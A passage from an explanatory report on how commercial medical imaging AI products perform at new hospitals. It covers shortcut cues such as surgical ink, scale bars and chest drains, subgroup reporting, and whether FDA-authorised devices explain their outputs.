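| Aidoc neck fracture, cleared 2019 | Small and colleagues, Lahey | 665 | 76% (68–83) | 97% (95–98) | 91.7% (82.7–96.9); 88.6% (81.2–93.8) |
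| Aidoc neck fracture | Voter and colleagues, Wisconsin | 1,904 | 54.9% (45.7–63.9) | 94.1% (92.9–95.1) | As above |
| Aidoc neck fracture | University of Washington | 2,653 | 88.9% (81.6–93.5) | 99.1% (98.7–99.4) | As above |
| First stroke product, authorised | Kunst and colleagues | 704 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 97%; 95.6% |
| Second stroke product, authorised | Kunst and colleagues | 642 | 90.7% | 97.9% | 87.8%; 89.6% |
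| Four chest X-ray products, CE-marked (pneumothorax) | Plesner and colleagues, Denmark | 2,040 | 63–90% | 98–100% | Not comparable |
| Seven eye screening systems, one authorised | Lee and colleagues, Seattle and Atlanta | 23,724 | 51.0–85.9% | 60.4–83.7% | Names withheld |
| Mammography, mostly commercial | 13 studies reviewed by Anderson and colleagues | 148,361 | AUC 0.66–0.97 | – | Not comparable |

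Aidoc's premarket tests met the common 80% goal for triage devices. At new hospitals, the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity fell below that goal in Geneva (79.7%), at Lahey (68%) and in Wisconsin (45.7%). Only the Washington result would have met the goal. RAPID ICH would have missed it on both sensitivity and specificity in Denmark.

### A change of threshold?

In all ten independent results for Aidoc's two products, sensitivity was lower and specificity higher than in the premarket figures. The company may have made the threshold stricter after clearance, or the hospitals' scanners may have led to slightly lower scores, which would have the same effect.

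A rough calculation can test this idea. Suppose that the scores of diseased patients and those of healthy patients each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have the same width. The AUC then follows from any one pair of sensitivity and specificity:

AUC = Φ((z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)) / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is its inverse, so z(0.84) is about 1. The premarket figures for the neck fracture software give an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.96 at Lahey, 0.99 at Washington and 0.88 at Wisconsin. On these assumptions, a stricter threshold could explain the entire fall in sensitivity at Lahey, from 91.7% to 76%, with almost no loss in the software's ability to distinguish fractured necks from healthy ones. At Wisconsin the software was worse at distinguishing them, and no choice of threshold would have restored the premarket figures.

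Triage software usually shows its users only whether it flagged a scan, not the score behind that decision, so most independent studies of these products can't report a full AUC. With the scores, hospitals could determine how accurate the products are at new sites.

### How the disease rate changes the value of an alert

When a disease is rarer, a smaller share of a device's alerts is correct, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table shows the results of applying the premarket figures for Aidoc's neck fracture software to 1,000 patients at three fracture rates.

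| Patients with a fracture | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 387 (as in the premarket test) | 355 | 70 | 84% |
| 100 | 92 | 103 | 47% |
| 19 | 17 | 112 | 13% |

The first row follows from the published percentages, which are consistent with 72 scans with a fracture and 114 without. The FDA summary gives the share of correct alerts as 47.2%, which matches the second row, so Aidoc seems to have adjusted the figure for a fracture rate of 10%. The last row uses a fracture rate of 1.9%, which Small and colleagues take from a study of patients with neck injuries.

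Small and colleagues made the same adjustment to their results. At Lahey, 21.5% of the patients had a fracture and 87% of the alerts were correct. If only 1.9% of patients had a fracture, 30% of the alerts would be correct. The share of radiologists' positive reports that were correct would also fall, from 87% to 32%. A low share of correct alerts therefore does not by itself show that the software is bad, and it is no evidence of a shortcut.

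In Denmark, only 21.3% of RAPID ICH's alerts were correct, and most of the false alerts came from the fall in specificity after premarket testing. Antulov and colleagues partly blame the low rate of haemorrhage, 7.5%, but at that rate about 56% of alerts would still have been correct if the software had kept its premarket sensitivity and specificity.

### How often does accuracy fall?

The broadest estimate comes from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), which compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms. Accuracy was lower on external data for 70 (81%). It fell by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

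These are mainly research models, because the comparison needs an internal result and it is usually the model's developers who publish one. A product on sale might lose less accuracy at a new hospital, because it has already passed a premarket test, often at several sites. It might also lose more, because developers who publish an external result choose where to run the test, while a product has to work wherever a customer installs it.

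A newer review, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026), pooled 44 studies of software that finds fractures on CT scans, including some commercial products. Sensitivity was 94% in internal tests and 85% in external ones, while specificity was about the same in both. Commercial products had sensitivities of 68–80%. The review compares different models in different studies, so the nine-point gap doesn't measure how much sensitivity any one model lost. The low figures for commercial products come from few studies, several of them on the neck and back, where fractures were hardest to detect.

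No equivalent rate exists for authorised devices, and the published tests can't supply one, partly because they cover too few products. The FDA's list has 1,230 radiology entries, but the hospital studies above allow a direct comparison for only five products. Coverage is also limited in pathology, where *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) found peer-reviewed external validation for 11 of 26 products on the European and British markets. Of 23 publications about those products, only four were independent of the vendors.

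Published tests may also be unrepresentative. A hospital may be more likely to publish its results when it finds a device missing nearly half of all fractures than when it finds the expected accuracy. Bias in the other direction is just as plausible, since vendors help fund or write many studies and have little reason to publicise a failure. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, a 2026 review, rates the certainty of the evidence as low and could not formally assess publication bias.

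Studies also differ in how they decide who has the disease. The Geneva study used the senior radiologist's report as the reference, so a scan with a haemorrhage that the radiologist overlooked would count as healthy. Savage's team accepted the answer whenever the software and the report agreed, and sent only disagreements to a further reader. This saves much work but leaves cases that both missed uncounted, which makes the software look more sensitive than it is. Antulov's team used a stricter method, in which two neuroradiologists read every scan without seeing the software's output, but few hospitals can manage this for thousands of scans.

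Finally, companies update the software faster than researchers publish studies of it. The Danish paper appeared in January 2026, but its scans date from the summer of 2021 and the version it tested is no longer current. Aidoc has had new versions of both its products cleared. In a later premarket test on 220 scans from five American sites, the haemorrhage software reached 96.2% sensitivity and 94.8% specificity (Innolitics, 2022). Innolitics reports 92.1% sensitivity and 92.6% specificity for a neck fracture version that Aidoc sent to the FDA in September 2024. The neck fracture studies from Lahey, Wisconsin and Washington all predate that version.

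An update can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (2026) describes a haemorrhage program whose developers accepted more false alerts to miss fewer patients. The updated version had lower specificity and overall accuracy than the first. Judged by overall accuracy alone, the update would be a failure, but a hospital that uses the program for triage might prefer it.

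## How often was a shortcut shown to be the cause?

Researchers have shown that one commercial imaging product, a skin cancer system with a European CE mark, relies on cues that are not signs of disease. The evidence on FDA-authorised devices is weaker. One makes more errors when a chest drain is present, and another makes more errors for patients of certain races or ages, but no one seems to have published a test that changed one of these factors and ran the device again.

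### Surgical ink

Moleanalyzer Pro, from the German company FotoFinder, scores magnified photographs of skin lesions from 0 to 1 and classifies any lesion scoring above 0.5 as malignant. Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before cutting it out, so ink may be more common in photographs of melanomas than of harmless moles.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a direct test of this cue. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped the ink out to make a third set of images. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

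| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Each lesion was compared with itself, with and without ink, so differences in patients, severity or diagnosis can't explain the extra false alarms. The system flagged 58 benign moles when they had ink, and at least 41 of those false alarms disappeared when the same moles had none. Ink therefore accounts for about 70% of the false alarms on marked moles.

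The cropped photographs are less convincing evidence because cropping also removes the surrounding skin. They led to fewer false alarms than the photographs that never had ink, so removing the ink can't be the only reason for the improvement.

Adding ink changed the classification of at least 38% of the benign moles. Taking a second photograph can also change the result, but far less often. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues took 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions at Heidelberg University Hospital, varying the zoom and rotation and sometimes just repeating the shot. Moleanalyzer Pro changed its classification in 7.5% of comparisons.

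The harm in a clinic depends on how many benign moles have ink on them. If one in ten did, specificity would fall from 84% to about 80%.

The researchers suspect that the training data contained too many melanomas with ink. Their experiment shows that the system responds to ink, but not why. Some melanomas have blue-grey areas, and a model trained on very few images with ink might misclassify ink as one of those areas. That would not strictly be a shortcut, because ink would not have predicted the diagnosis in the training data. Both explanations would produce the same false alarms but might need different remedies, and only someone with access to FotoFinder's training images could check which is correct.

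### Scale bars and dark corners

Many skin cameras add a scale bar, a small ruler, to the picture. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, Moleanalyzer Pro had a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the bars reduced its specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, and at 0% the system flagged every benign mole.

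Two of the six bars also lowered the AUC significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520. An AUC of 0.520 is close to chance, so no threshold would help with that bar. At least two of the bars that severely reduced specificity had no significant effect on the AUC. With those bars, the scores of moles and melanomas must have risen together, so a higher threshold could have undone most of the damage.

Another common artefact, the dark corners that a dermatoscope's round tube can leave in a picture, affected the system less. Researchers added dark corners to photographs of 233 lesions. Small and medium corners made little difference. Large ones raised false alarms from 6 to 21 among 173 benign lesions but did not change the AUC.

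A patient's sex made no clear difference either. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2022) tested Moleanalyzer Pro on 1,549 photographs, half of them from women. Sensitivity was 87.0% for women and 87.1% for men, and specificity was 98.7% for women and 96.9% for men. The result is reassuring because women supplied only 40% of the images in the public collections that developers often use for training. A system can evidently rely on one irrelevant cue and ignore another, so testing the effect of ink provides little evidence about the effect of sex, and vice versa.

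The best evidence comes from dermatology, probably because a doctor can safely retake a photograph. Moleanalyzer Pro also gives its user a score, unlike most triage software for radiology.

### Chest drains

The closest thing to such evidence for an FDA-cleared device concerns the chest drain, the cue that misled Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' research model. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Detection of Pneumothorax* (2022) compares Annalise's triage device with a panel of chest radiologists. The test used 985 X-rays from four American hospitals, 435 of them with a pneumothorax. The device had a sensitivity of 94.3%, a specificity of 92.0% and an AUC of 0.979. Annalise funded the study and employed some of its authors.

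For each X-ray with a pneumothorax in the original report, the researchers took the next X-ray without one from the same machine. A model that recognised only the machine or the hospital would therefore gain almost nothing. Badgeley's hip fracture model similarly lost its advantage when the comparison patients came from similar circumstances. Recognising the machine therefore can't explain much of the device's AUC of 0.979.

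Most of the subgroup results were also good. The device had an AUC of at least 0.95, and a sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%, for both sexes, for every age group, and for patients lying down or upright. Two groups defined by equipment manufacturer fell short, but they had few pneumothorax cases. The device missed two of seven in one group and one of two in the other.

The results were worse for X-rays that showed a chest drain. The device flagged more than half of the patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. It did equally badly when air had leaked under the skin or into the middle of the chest, both of which often accompany a pneumothorax.

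The paper suggests that the model may use these findings to identify a pneumothorax. Using the drain this way would be a shortcut. Among X-rays with a drain, the AUC was still above 0.90, so the device usually scored a collapsed lung higher than a normal one. This result would be expected if the model used the appearance of the lung and also raised its score when a drain was present.

Errors in the reference diagnosis could produce the same pattern. The original reports described a pneumothorax in about 500 of the patients, but the panel confirmed fewer. The paper's proposed explanation is that the panel saw only the X-ray, while the original doctors also had the patient's history and sometimes a CT scan. Some of the "healthy" patients may therefore have had a small pneumothorax that the panel couldn't see, in which case some of the false alarms were correct. This is most likely in patients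 with a drain, since most of them had recently had a pneumothorax.

X-rays of the same patient taken shortly before and after a drain is removed could help separate these explanations. If the lung looked the same but the score dropped, the device was responding to the drain.

Even if Annalise's device relies on drains, it doesn't seem to do worse on untreated patients the way Oakden-Rayner's research model did. The study lists no drop in performance on X-rays without a drain.

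The company had reason to look for this problem. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) had already compared a commercial chest X-ray product's performance on images with and without a visible drain. The corresponding author worked at Annalise, and Oakden-Rayner was a co-author. A published warning about research models can evidently lead a manufacturer to run the right subgroup analysis, at least when the cue is as well known as a chest drain.

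### A software update in Scottish breast screening

Mia, a CE-marked product from the British company Kheiron, scores mammograms for signs of cancer. Researchers in Aberdeen ran it on mammograms from 55,916 women who attended routine screening in north-east Scotland. At the manufacturer's threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had not previously evaluated Mia on that model of mammography machine.

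Kheiron then supplied a higher threshold based on some of the local images, which uncovered a second problem. Although Mia had not changed, the share of women it would recall jumped on a different date for each of four machines, and each date matched an update to that machine's software.

| Women recalled per month | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
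| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary subgroup analysis, because the women who came for screening are unlikely to have changed abruptly on four dates, each time coinciding with an update. The human readers' recall rates stayed in much the same range, which also counts against a sudden change in the patients. The update must have altered the images in a way that raised Mia's scores.

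The Aberdeen data don't show whether Mia had learned a shortcut. If images with a similar look in Kheiron's training data came mostly from clinics that examine women with suspected cancer, Mia could have learned to treat that look as a sign of cancer. But a model with no shortcut can also give higher scores when an update sharpens an image or increases its contrast, because small spots stand out more.

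Using separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.27 and 0.43, lowered the overall recall rate to 13.0%. Mia still flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening (91.4%), compared with 261 for the first human reader. Mia could therefore still distinguish cancers from healthy breasts, and the threshold setting caused most of the problem.

Sharma and Ng (2023), a study with Kheiron staff among its authors, was more favourable, concluding that AI could replace one of the two human readers in breast screening across different screening programmes, types of equipment and countries. Good results on several types of equipment don't rule out poor results on another type, or on the same machine after an update. The Aberdeen machines were all the same make and model, so breaking down the results by model, as the FDA's regulations suggest, would have shown no differences.

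Staggered updates are also more informative than a comparison of two sites. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* covers four algorithms, including products from iCAD and Transpara, on 112,621 mammograms from two British screening sites, one with Philips machines and the other with GE. Because each site used only one make of machine, a difference in results between the sites could come from the machines or from the women screened.

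### False alarms by race, age and breast density

*Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm* (Nguyen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested an FDA-authorised product on three-dimensional mammograms from 4,855 women. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood* identifies the product as ProFound AI 3.0, made by iCAD. None of the women was diagnosed with cancer in the following two years, so any mammogram the product flagged was a false positive.

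The product gives each examination two scores. The case score estimates how likely the woman is to have cancer now, and the risk score estimates how likely she is to develop it within a year. The table shows the odds of a false alarm relative to a comparison group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Score | Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Black women | White women | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) |
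| Case | Asian women | White women | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
| Case | Aged 71–80 | Aged 51–60 | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) |
| Case | Aged 41–50 | Aged 51–60 | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) |
| Risk | Black women | White women | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) |
| Risk | Aged 61–70 | Aged 51–60 | 3.5 (2.4–5.1) |
| Risk | Extremely dense breasts | Fatty breasts | 2.8 (1.3–5.8) |

An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to an increase of slightly less than 50% in the chance of a false alarm. If 10% of White women had a false alarm, about 14% of Black women and 7% of Asian women would have one.

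The results for the risk score are the least surprising. Age and dense breast tissue raise the risk of cancer, so a model can legitimately use them to predict future cancer, and its scores should be higher for older women and women with dense breasts. More of these women will then score above the threshold without developing cancer.

The racial difference in the case score is harder to explain. Nguyen and colleagues analysed race, age and breast density together, so a difference in average age or density between the groups probably doesn't explain it. The product may have learned to associate some feature of Black women's mammograms with cancer. Gichoya and colleagues showed that research models can identify race from a mammogram, but that doesn't mean this product uses race in its score.

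Harmless features that resemble cancer may also be more common in some groups. The Radiological Society of North America's summary of the study (RSNA, 2024) includes one false alarm, in which the software marked calcium deposits in the blood vessels of a 59-year-old Black woman's breast as suspicious and gave the examination a case score of 96. Calcium deposits can also be a sign of breast cancer, so the software seems to have mistaken harmless deposits for cancer, and no shortcut is needed to explain the error. One case can't account for the whole racial difference, but counting such deposits in each group would show how much of it they explain.

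A study of healthy women also can't show whether the product detects cancer equally well in each group. If it gave all Black women slightly higher scores, they would have more false alarms and fewer missed cancers, and a separate threshold for them would even out both rates. If it was worse at reading their mammograms, they could have more false alarms and more missed cancers.

### How many studies could have found a pattern?

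Few published studies report enough detail to find a difference like the one in the breast study. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies, published up to November 2024, that tested commercial radiology products on outside patients. The studies covered 252 products with American or European authorisation.

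| Tests of commercial radiology products | Studies |
|---|---|
| All | 545 |
| No evident tie between the authors and the manufacturer | 276 |
| Number of patients given by sex, age or race | 392 |
| Accuracy given by sex, age or race | 83 |
| Both number of patients and accuracy given | 77 |
| Both given by race or ethnicity | 8 |

The 77 studies covered 52 products. No study gave both figures for the other 200, about four in five of the products. More than half of all the products (135) had only one study of any kind. At the other extreme, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray product, had 34 studies, 16 of which reported accuracy by subgroup.

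Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results, and neither manufacturer funding nor author ties to the manufacturer made a detectable difference. Independent researchers also leave these results out, so companies hiding bad results can't fully explain the gap.

Walston and colleagues use a simple formula to show how much an overall figure can hide. If a product's overall sensitivity is *S* and a group makes up a share *x* of the diseased patients, the lowest possible sensitivity in that group is

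minimum = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

or zero if the result is negative. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every missed patient belongs to the group. Suppose a product finds 84 of 100 diseased patients, 47 of whom are women. If all 16 missed patients were women, sensitivity among women would be 31 of 47, or 66%. For a group of only 14 patients, it could be zero.

The same calculation applies to chest drains. In the NIH test set, 20% of the pneumothorax cases had no drain. With that proportion, a product with an overall sensitivity of 94% could have a sensitivity as low as 70% for patients without a drain. If its overall sensitivity were 80%, the common goal for triage devices, it could miss all of them. These are worst cases, not estimates, but a reader can't rule them out from the overall figure alone.

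Reporting results by subgroup doesn't help if the subgroups are too small. Walston and colleagues examined 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software and judged that 14 probably had too few patients to compare men and women reliably. One study had 1,232 patients but would have needed about 2,800.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports on two versions of DERM, a British skin cancer product, at two hospital organisations. The older version caught 96.0% of skin cancers at one and 99.3% at the other, and the newer version caught 98.9% and 100%, so there is no sign of a large site effect on sensitivity. The study also covered 159 lesions from patients with the darkest skin, but only three were cancer or a precursor of it. DERM referred all three, but this is weak evidence because, with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval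 for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 100%.

Walston and colleagues counted only results by sex, age and race. They note that many studies already compare scanner manufacturers or clinical settings, but they did not count those studies. They also had no category for treatments such as chest drains. No one appears to know how many of the 545 studies examined any of these factors.

### The count so far

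The table lists the products in this section for which researchers examined a site, scanner or patient factor, or a visible artefact. "CE-marked" means the tests describe a European authorisation but no American one.

| Product | Status | Errors were more common with | No clear difference by | Did researchers change the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moleanalyzer Pro | CE-marked | Ink, four of six scale bars, large dark corners | Two scale bars, smaller dark corners, sex | Yes, and the output changed |
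| Annalise pneumothorax triage | FDA-cleared | Chest drains, air outside the lungs | Sex, age, position | No |
| Mia | CE-marked | A software update to the mammography machine | Machine (sensitivity only) | Not on the same women |
| ProFound AI 3.0 | FDA-authorised | Race, age, breast density | – | No |
| DERM | In use in the UK | – | Hospital (sensitivity only) | No |

Errors were correlated with some factor for four of these five products, and a direct test showed that one of the five relied on a cue. The table leaves out the hospital tests of Aidoc's products, RAPID ICH and the two stroke products because those tests measured overall accuracy or compared accuracy across kinds of disease, such as bleeding at one site or several. Such results can reveal a weakness but can't show that a shortcut caused it.

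These five products are not a fair sample of products on sale, because researchers tend to test a product for a cue when they already suspect a problem. The results therefore don't show that one product in five relies on a shortcut. Dividing by the 252 products in the review would not give a better estimate, because it would treat every untested product as free of shortcuts. Moleanalyzer Pro, a dermatology product, also isn't among the 252.

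A rate per product is also hard to define, because each test covers only a few cues. Moleanalyzer Pro counts as faulty because of the test with ink, but it would have counted as sound if the only test had compared men and women. The other four products might prove faulty if tested with other cues. Each result also applies to only one version of the software, and a later version may have lost the fault or acquired a new one.

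Some relevant tests may be hard to find. Walston and colleagues had trouble identifying studies of commercial products because the standard index terms for medical papers don't distinguish these from studies of research models. Companies may also have altered cues in tests that only the FDA has seen. Published studies have not shown that any FDA-authorised device relies on a shortcut, but apparently none of them tested such a device by changing the cue.

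## Do cleared devices explain their outputs?

Most cleared devices don't explain their outputs. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) reviewed the public records of 104 imaging products to see what each one shows its user, and found that products most often gave no explanation. The explanations that were given usually showed where a finding was, which doesn't show what the model relied on to find it.

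### The audit of 104 products

The FDA uses product codes to sort devices into narrow types. The team chose ten codes for software that triages, detects or diagnoses, and left out the codes for general image processing. They retrieved every product under those codes from the FDA's databases for all three routes to market. Two researchers reviewed each product, taking its intended use and outputs from the public summary. When a summary was ambiguous, as a few were, they also consulted the product's online documentation. They excluded products that used only techniques older than deep learning.

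This gave them 140 clearances (they use the word for all three routes) from January 2016 to October 2023. They counted only the latest version of each product, which left 104 products for 37 diseases or conditions. Of these products, 59% were triage devices and 19% were detection devices.

McNamara and colleagues distinguish a device's main prediction from any supporting information it shows. Most products gave a yes-or-no prediction. Numerical scores were less common, and categories such as "low" and "high" suspicion were about a third as common as scores. A yes-or-no output makes a shortcut harder to find from outside, because a cue can raise the underlying score a lot without changing what the user sees.

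The table shows what the products offered in support of the prediction.

| Kind of explanation | What the clinician sees | Products |
|---|---|---|
| None | A result for the whole image or scan | The most common category, which includes every triage device |
| Localisation | A box or heatmap showing where the finding is | By far the most common kind offered |
| Semantic | A description in words, such as "round" | 5 |
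| Quantitative | A measurement, such as a width of 2 cm | 5 |
| Exemplar | Similar cases from the training data | 1 |
| Counterfactual | A minimally changed image that flips the output | 0 |

If 59% of the 104 products (61) were triage devices, at most 43 offered any explanation. That count uses a generous definition, which includes localisation, or marking suspicious areas. Those marks are a detection device's main output. Without localisation, at most 11 products offered any explanation.

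The localisation category also groups boxes with heatmaps. Some heatmaps are saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of the image affected the output, while others show where the software estimates the disease to be.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count, and about half of the AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 have decision dates after the period the audit covered. Newer products may explain their outputs more, particularly in words, now that software can write fluent text.

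### Why triage devices show so little

A triage device isn't allowed to draw a box on the image. The regulation in the eCFR defines the type as software that "does not mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location" in the image. The entry for triage software in FDA's *Product Classification* database is stricter, defining it as providing no information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". Read literally, that also excludes a measurement, a verbal description or a set of similar cases.

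The restriction fits the way the FDA tests these products. A radiologist who sees a box will look there first and may look less carefully elsewhere, so a company that adds boxes ought to show that radiologists read better with them. A standalone test can be enough for an alert without boxes. McNamara and colleagues also cite a letter in which the FDA reminded healthcare providers that stroke triage software is not diagnostic and can't rule out a blocked artery.

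Companies, however, choose which type of device to submit. All 14 haemorrhage products in the audit were triage devices, while the 14 breast cancer products included triage, detection, diagnosis and combined devices. The combined type covers fractures, lesions and "other disease-specific findings", which seems broad enough to include haemorrhage. A company could probably have sought authorisation for haemorrhage software that marks the bleed, but it would have had to show that clinicians perform better with it. Triage devices lack explanations because of the rule, but companies choose to submit triage devices partly for commercial reasons.

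The definition covers what the device shows its users, so the rule does not limit what a company does in its own laboratory. A manufacturer could make a heatmap for every scan in its test set, give them all to the FDA, and sell a product that displays only an alert.

### Explanations for clinicians and for reviewers

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) says that a developer wants an explanation of why a model behaves as it does, while a clinician wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. A developer who learns that one group of patients was scarce in the training data, for example, can collect more data. The paper is by FDA scientists but gives their own views, not FDA policy. An FDA reviewer looking for a shortcut needs the developer's kind of explanation.

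A box gives only the clinician's kind of explanation. Suppose a detection device scores each shadow on a chest X-ray as 3*a* + 2*b*, where *a* measures how much the shadow looks like a nodule and *b* depends on the look the scanner gives the image. The device draws a box if the score is at least 1. A faint shadow with *a* = 0.3 scores 0.9 on a scanner where *b* = 0, and gets no box. On a scanner where *b* = 0.2, the same shadow scores 1.3 and gets one. The box is around a real shadow, and the radiologist cannot tell that the scanner made the difference.

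Lago and colleagues call an explanation *plausible* if it agrees with what an expert would point to, such as the lesion itself. They say it has *fidelity* if it reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a flawed model tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted the background would be implausible but faithful to the model, and a reviewer would want to see it because it would reveal the flaw.

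The order of testing that Lago and colleagues recommend could therefore lead a company to miss a shortcut. They would check first that a heatmap stays stable under small changes to the image, then that it is plausible, then that it has fidelity, and only then ask clinicians whether it is useful. This order is meant to save clinicians' time by discarding poor explanations early. But if a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful heatmap will fail the plausibility check, and a company that follows the order mechanically might replace the heatmap method when it should investigate the model. Lago and colleagues do say that plausibility and fidelity need separate evaluation, and they designed the framework for explanations shown to clinicians. A reviewer looking for shortcuts would do better to check fidelity first and treat an implausible result as a warning about the model.

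They also tried two heatmap methods on one research model, not an authorised product, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Changing the X-ray dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the heatmaps, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the model to see how much each contributes, matched the position of the lesions better and scored higher on fidelity than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns of activity inside the network. Two manufacturers could therefore both report that they had "checked the heatmaps" when one check was much more useful than the other.

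Developers sometimes use explanations without passing them on to users. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, covers 20 studies of AI for imaging at the point of care, and 15 did not mention explanation. In three, the researchers used heatmaps or similar methods during development but did not show them to clinical users. Only two showed clinicians an explanation, and neither tested whether the clinicians understood it. These are published studies, not a sample of authorised devices, but companies could also use explanations only during development. A product that McNamara and colleagues put under "none" may therefore have been examined with saliency maps before release.

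### What the FDA asks for

The special controls for radiology software require a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, limitations and "each major component or block". They don't require an explanation of which image features drive the output. A description of the design isn't enough to identify those features, because two networks with the same design can learn different cues from different training data.

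In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency. Tazbaz (2024), then director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, presented them in *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* as a step towards harmonising practice between countries.

FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* sets out principles that use "logic" to mean information about how a device reached a result, and "explainability" to mean how far people can understand that logic. The principles describe sharing the logic as valuable "when this information is available and easily understood". A deep neural network's logic is often neither available nor easily understood, so a company could follow the principles closely and still not explain how its device reached a result. The regulators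 also offer the principles only as considerations.

Other parts of the principles may be more useful against shortcuts. The regulators encourage companies to describe their training and test data, disclose known biases and ways the device fails, and name poorly represented patient groups. They also suggest telling hospitals how to test a device locally before using it. A hospital could use that information to check for a suspected shortcut itself, even without a heatmap.

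In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA is more cautious about explanations, which it treats as part of the user's screen. It accepts that they can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence, but warns that poorly designed ones "could also significantly mislead users". It recommends that companies test any explanation they display. It also wants the labelling to explain any extra visualisations, and mentions heatmaps as something users might be able to switch on and off.

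There is some evidence for the warning. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review of research on explanations shown to clinicians, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was too small to count as a benefit, and when the surgeons changed a decision in response to the explanations, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In other studies, clinicians tended to rate saliency maps as understandable and trustworthy, so a company that only asked its users whether they liked the maps could easily miss the problem.

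The draft discusses false associations but doesn't propose using explanations to find them. The FDA acknowledges that the variables in a complex model may make no sense to a person, and relies on good test data instead. This choice is defensible because heatmaps can be unreliable, but it gives companies little regulatory reason to submit an analysis of what their models rely on.

The guidance is still a draft, so its wording could change. Taylor reports that the FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI this fiscal year, which could affect products that explain their findings in written text.

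### Examples from the public summaries

Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, for example, checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax and fluid around the lungs. According to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, it gives one result for the whole case and is "not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image". Innolitics describes MammoSightAI, a triage device for mammograms, as attaching the tag "Suspicious" to an examination and providing no further diagnostic information.

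Detection devices show more. According to Innolitics, Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection circles suspected nodules, and radiologists see the circles only after finishing their own first reading. Innolitics also reports that the DeepTek CXR Analyzer annotates suspicious regions in four categories: lungs, pleura, cardiac and hardware. Hardware presumably includes tubes and other devices in the chest. Having a separate category for it suggests that the software can recognise these objects, but doesn't show whether its findings in the pleura, where a pneumothorax occurs, depend on them.

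Some displays that look like explanations are predictions. Avenda's prostate software shows a map of where cancer is likely to be, and the doctor picks a threshold to turn the map into a boundary. The software also gives a confidence score that the boundary contains all the significant cancer. Innolitics reports that this score comes from a lookup table built on earlier cases with known results. The doctor can use the score to judge how far to trust the boundary, but it doesn't show which features of the scan produced the map.

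Clairity's Allix5, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in May 2025, estimates a woman's five-year risk of developing breast cancer as a percentage. The summary on Innolitics reports reproducibility studies in which agreement between repeated results was 0.83 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Agreement that high suggests little random variation, but it can't rule out a shortcut. Allix5 accepts mammograms from only two models of machine, both made by Hologic.

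None of these six descriptions mentions a saliency map, a counterfactual or any similar analysis as evidence of what the model relies on. But the descriptions mainly cover outputs, so the companies may still have done such an analysis. McNamara and colleagues also recorded what devices display, and no audit seems to have searched the summaries for explanations submitted as evidence. The draft guidance would not necessarily make such explanations public. In it, the FDA recommends that public summaries cover the class of model, its limitations, the training and test data and the uncertainty of its predictions, but does not list evidence about the cues the model uses.

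## Do explanation methods reveal shortcuts?

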